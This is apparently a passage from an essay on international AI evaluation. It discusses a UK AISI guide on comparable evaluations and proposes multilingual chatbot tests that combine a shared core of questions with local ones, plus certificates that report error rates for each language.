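The network has begun to move in this direction. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) argues that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. Their guide recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but allows different prompts when the purpose requires them. It covers only automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves agents largely to other guides. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to work on agents next.

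Local tests can differ so much that their scores can't be compared. One remedy is to use a common core of questions that translate well in every country, and add local questions about each country's laws, diseases or types of fraud. The core would show how the model's performance varied between languages, and the local questions would show whether it was good enough for that country. People from each country would have to write the local questions and grade a sample of the answers, which would also give them some of the control that Adan and colleagues want.

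A certificate based on this method should state the version tested, the error rate in each language, and how often local users followed wrong advice. A certificate that said only "pass" would hide these differences and impose one country's standard on the rest. With the figures, each government could decide whether the chatbot was good enough for its own patients, and the patients could find out what level of error their government had accepted.
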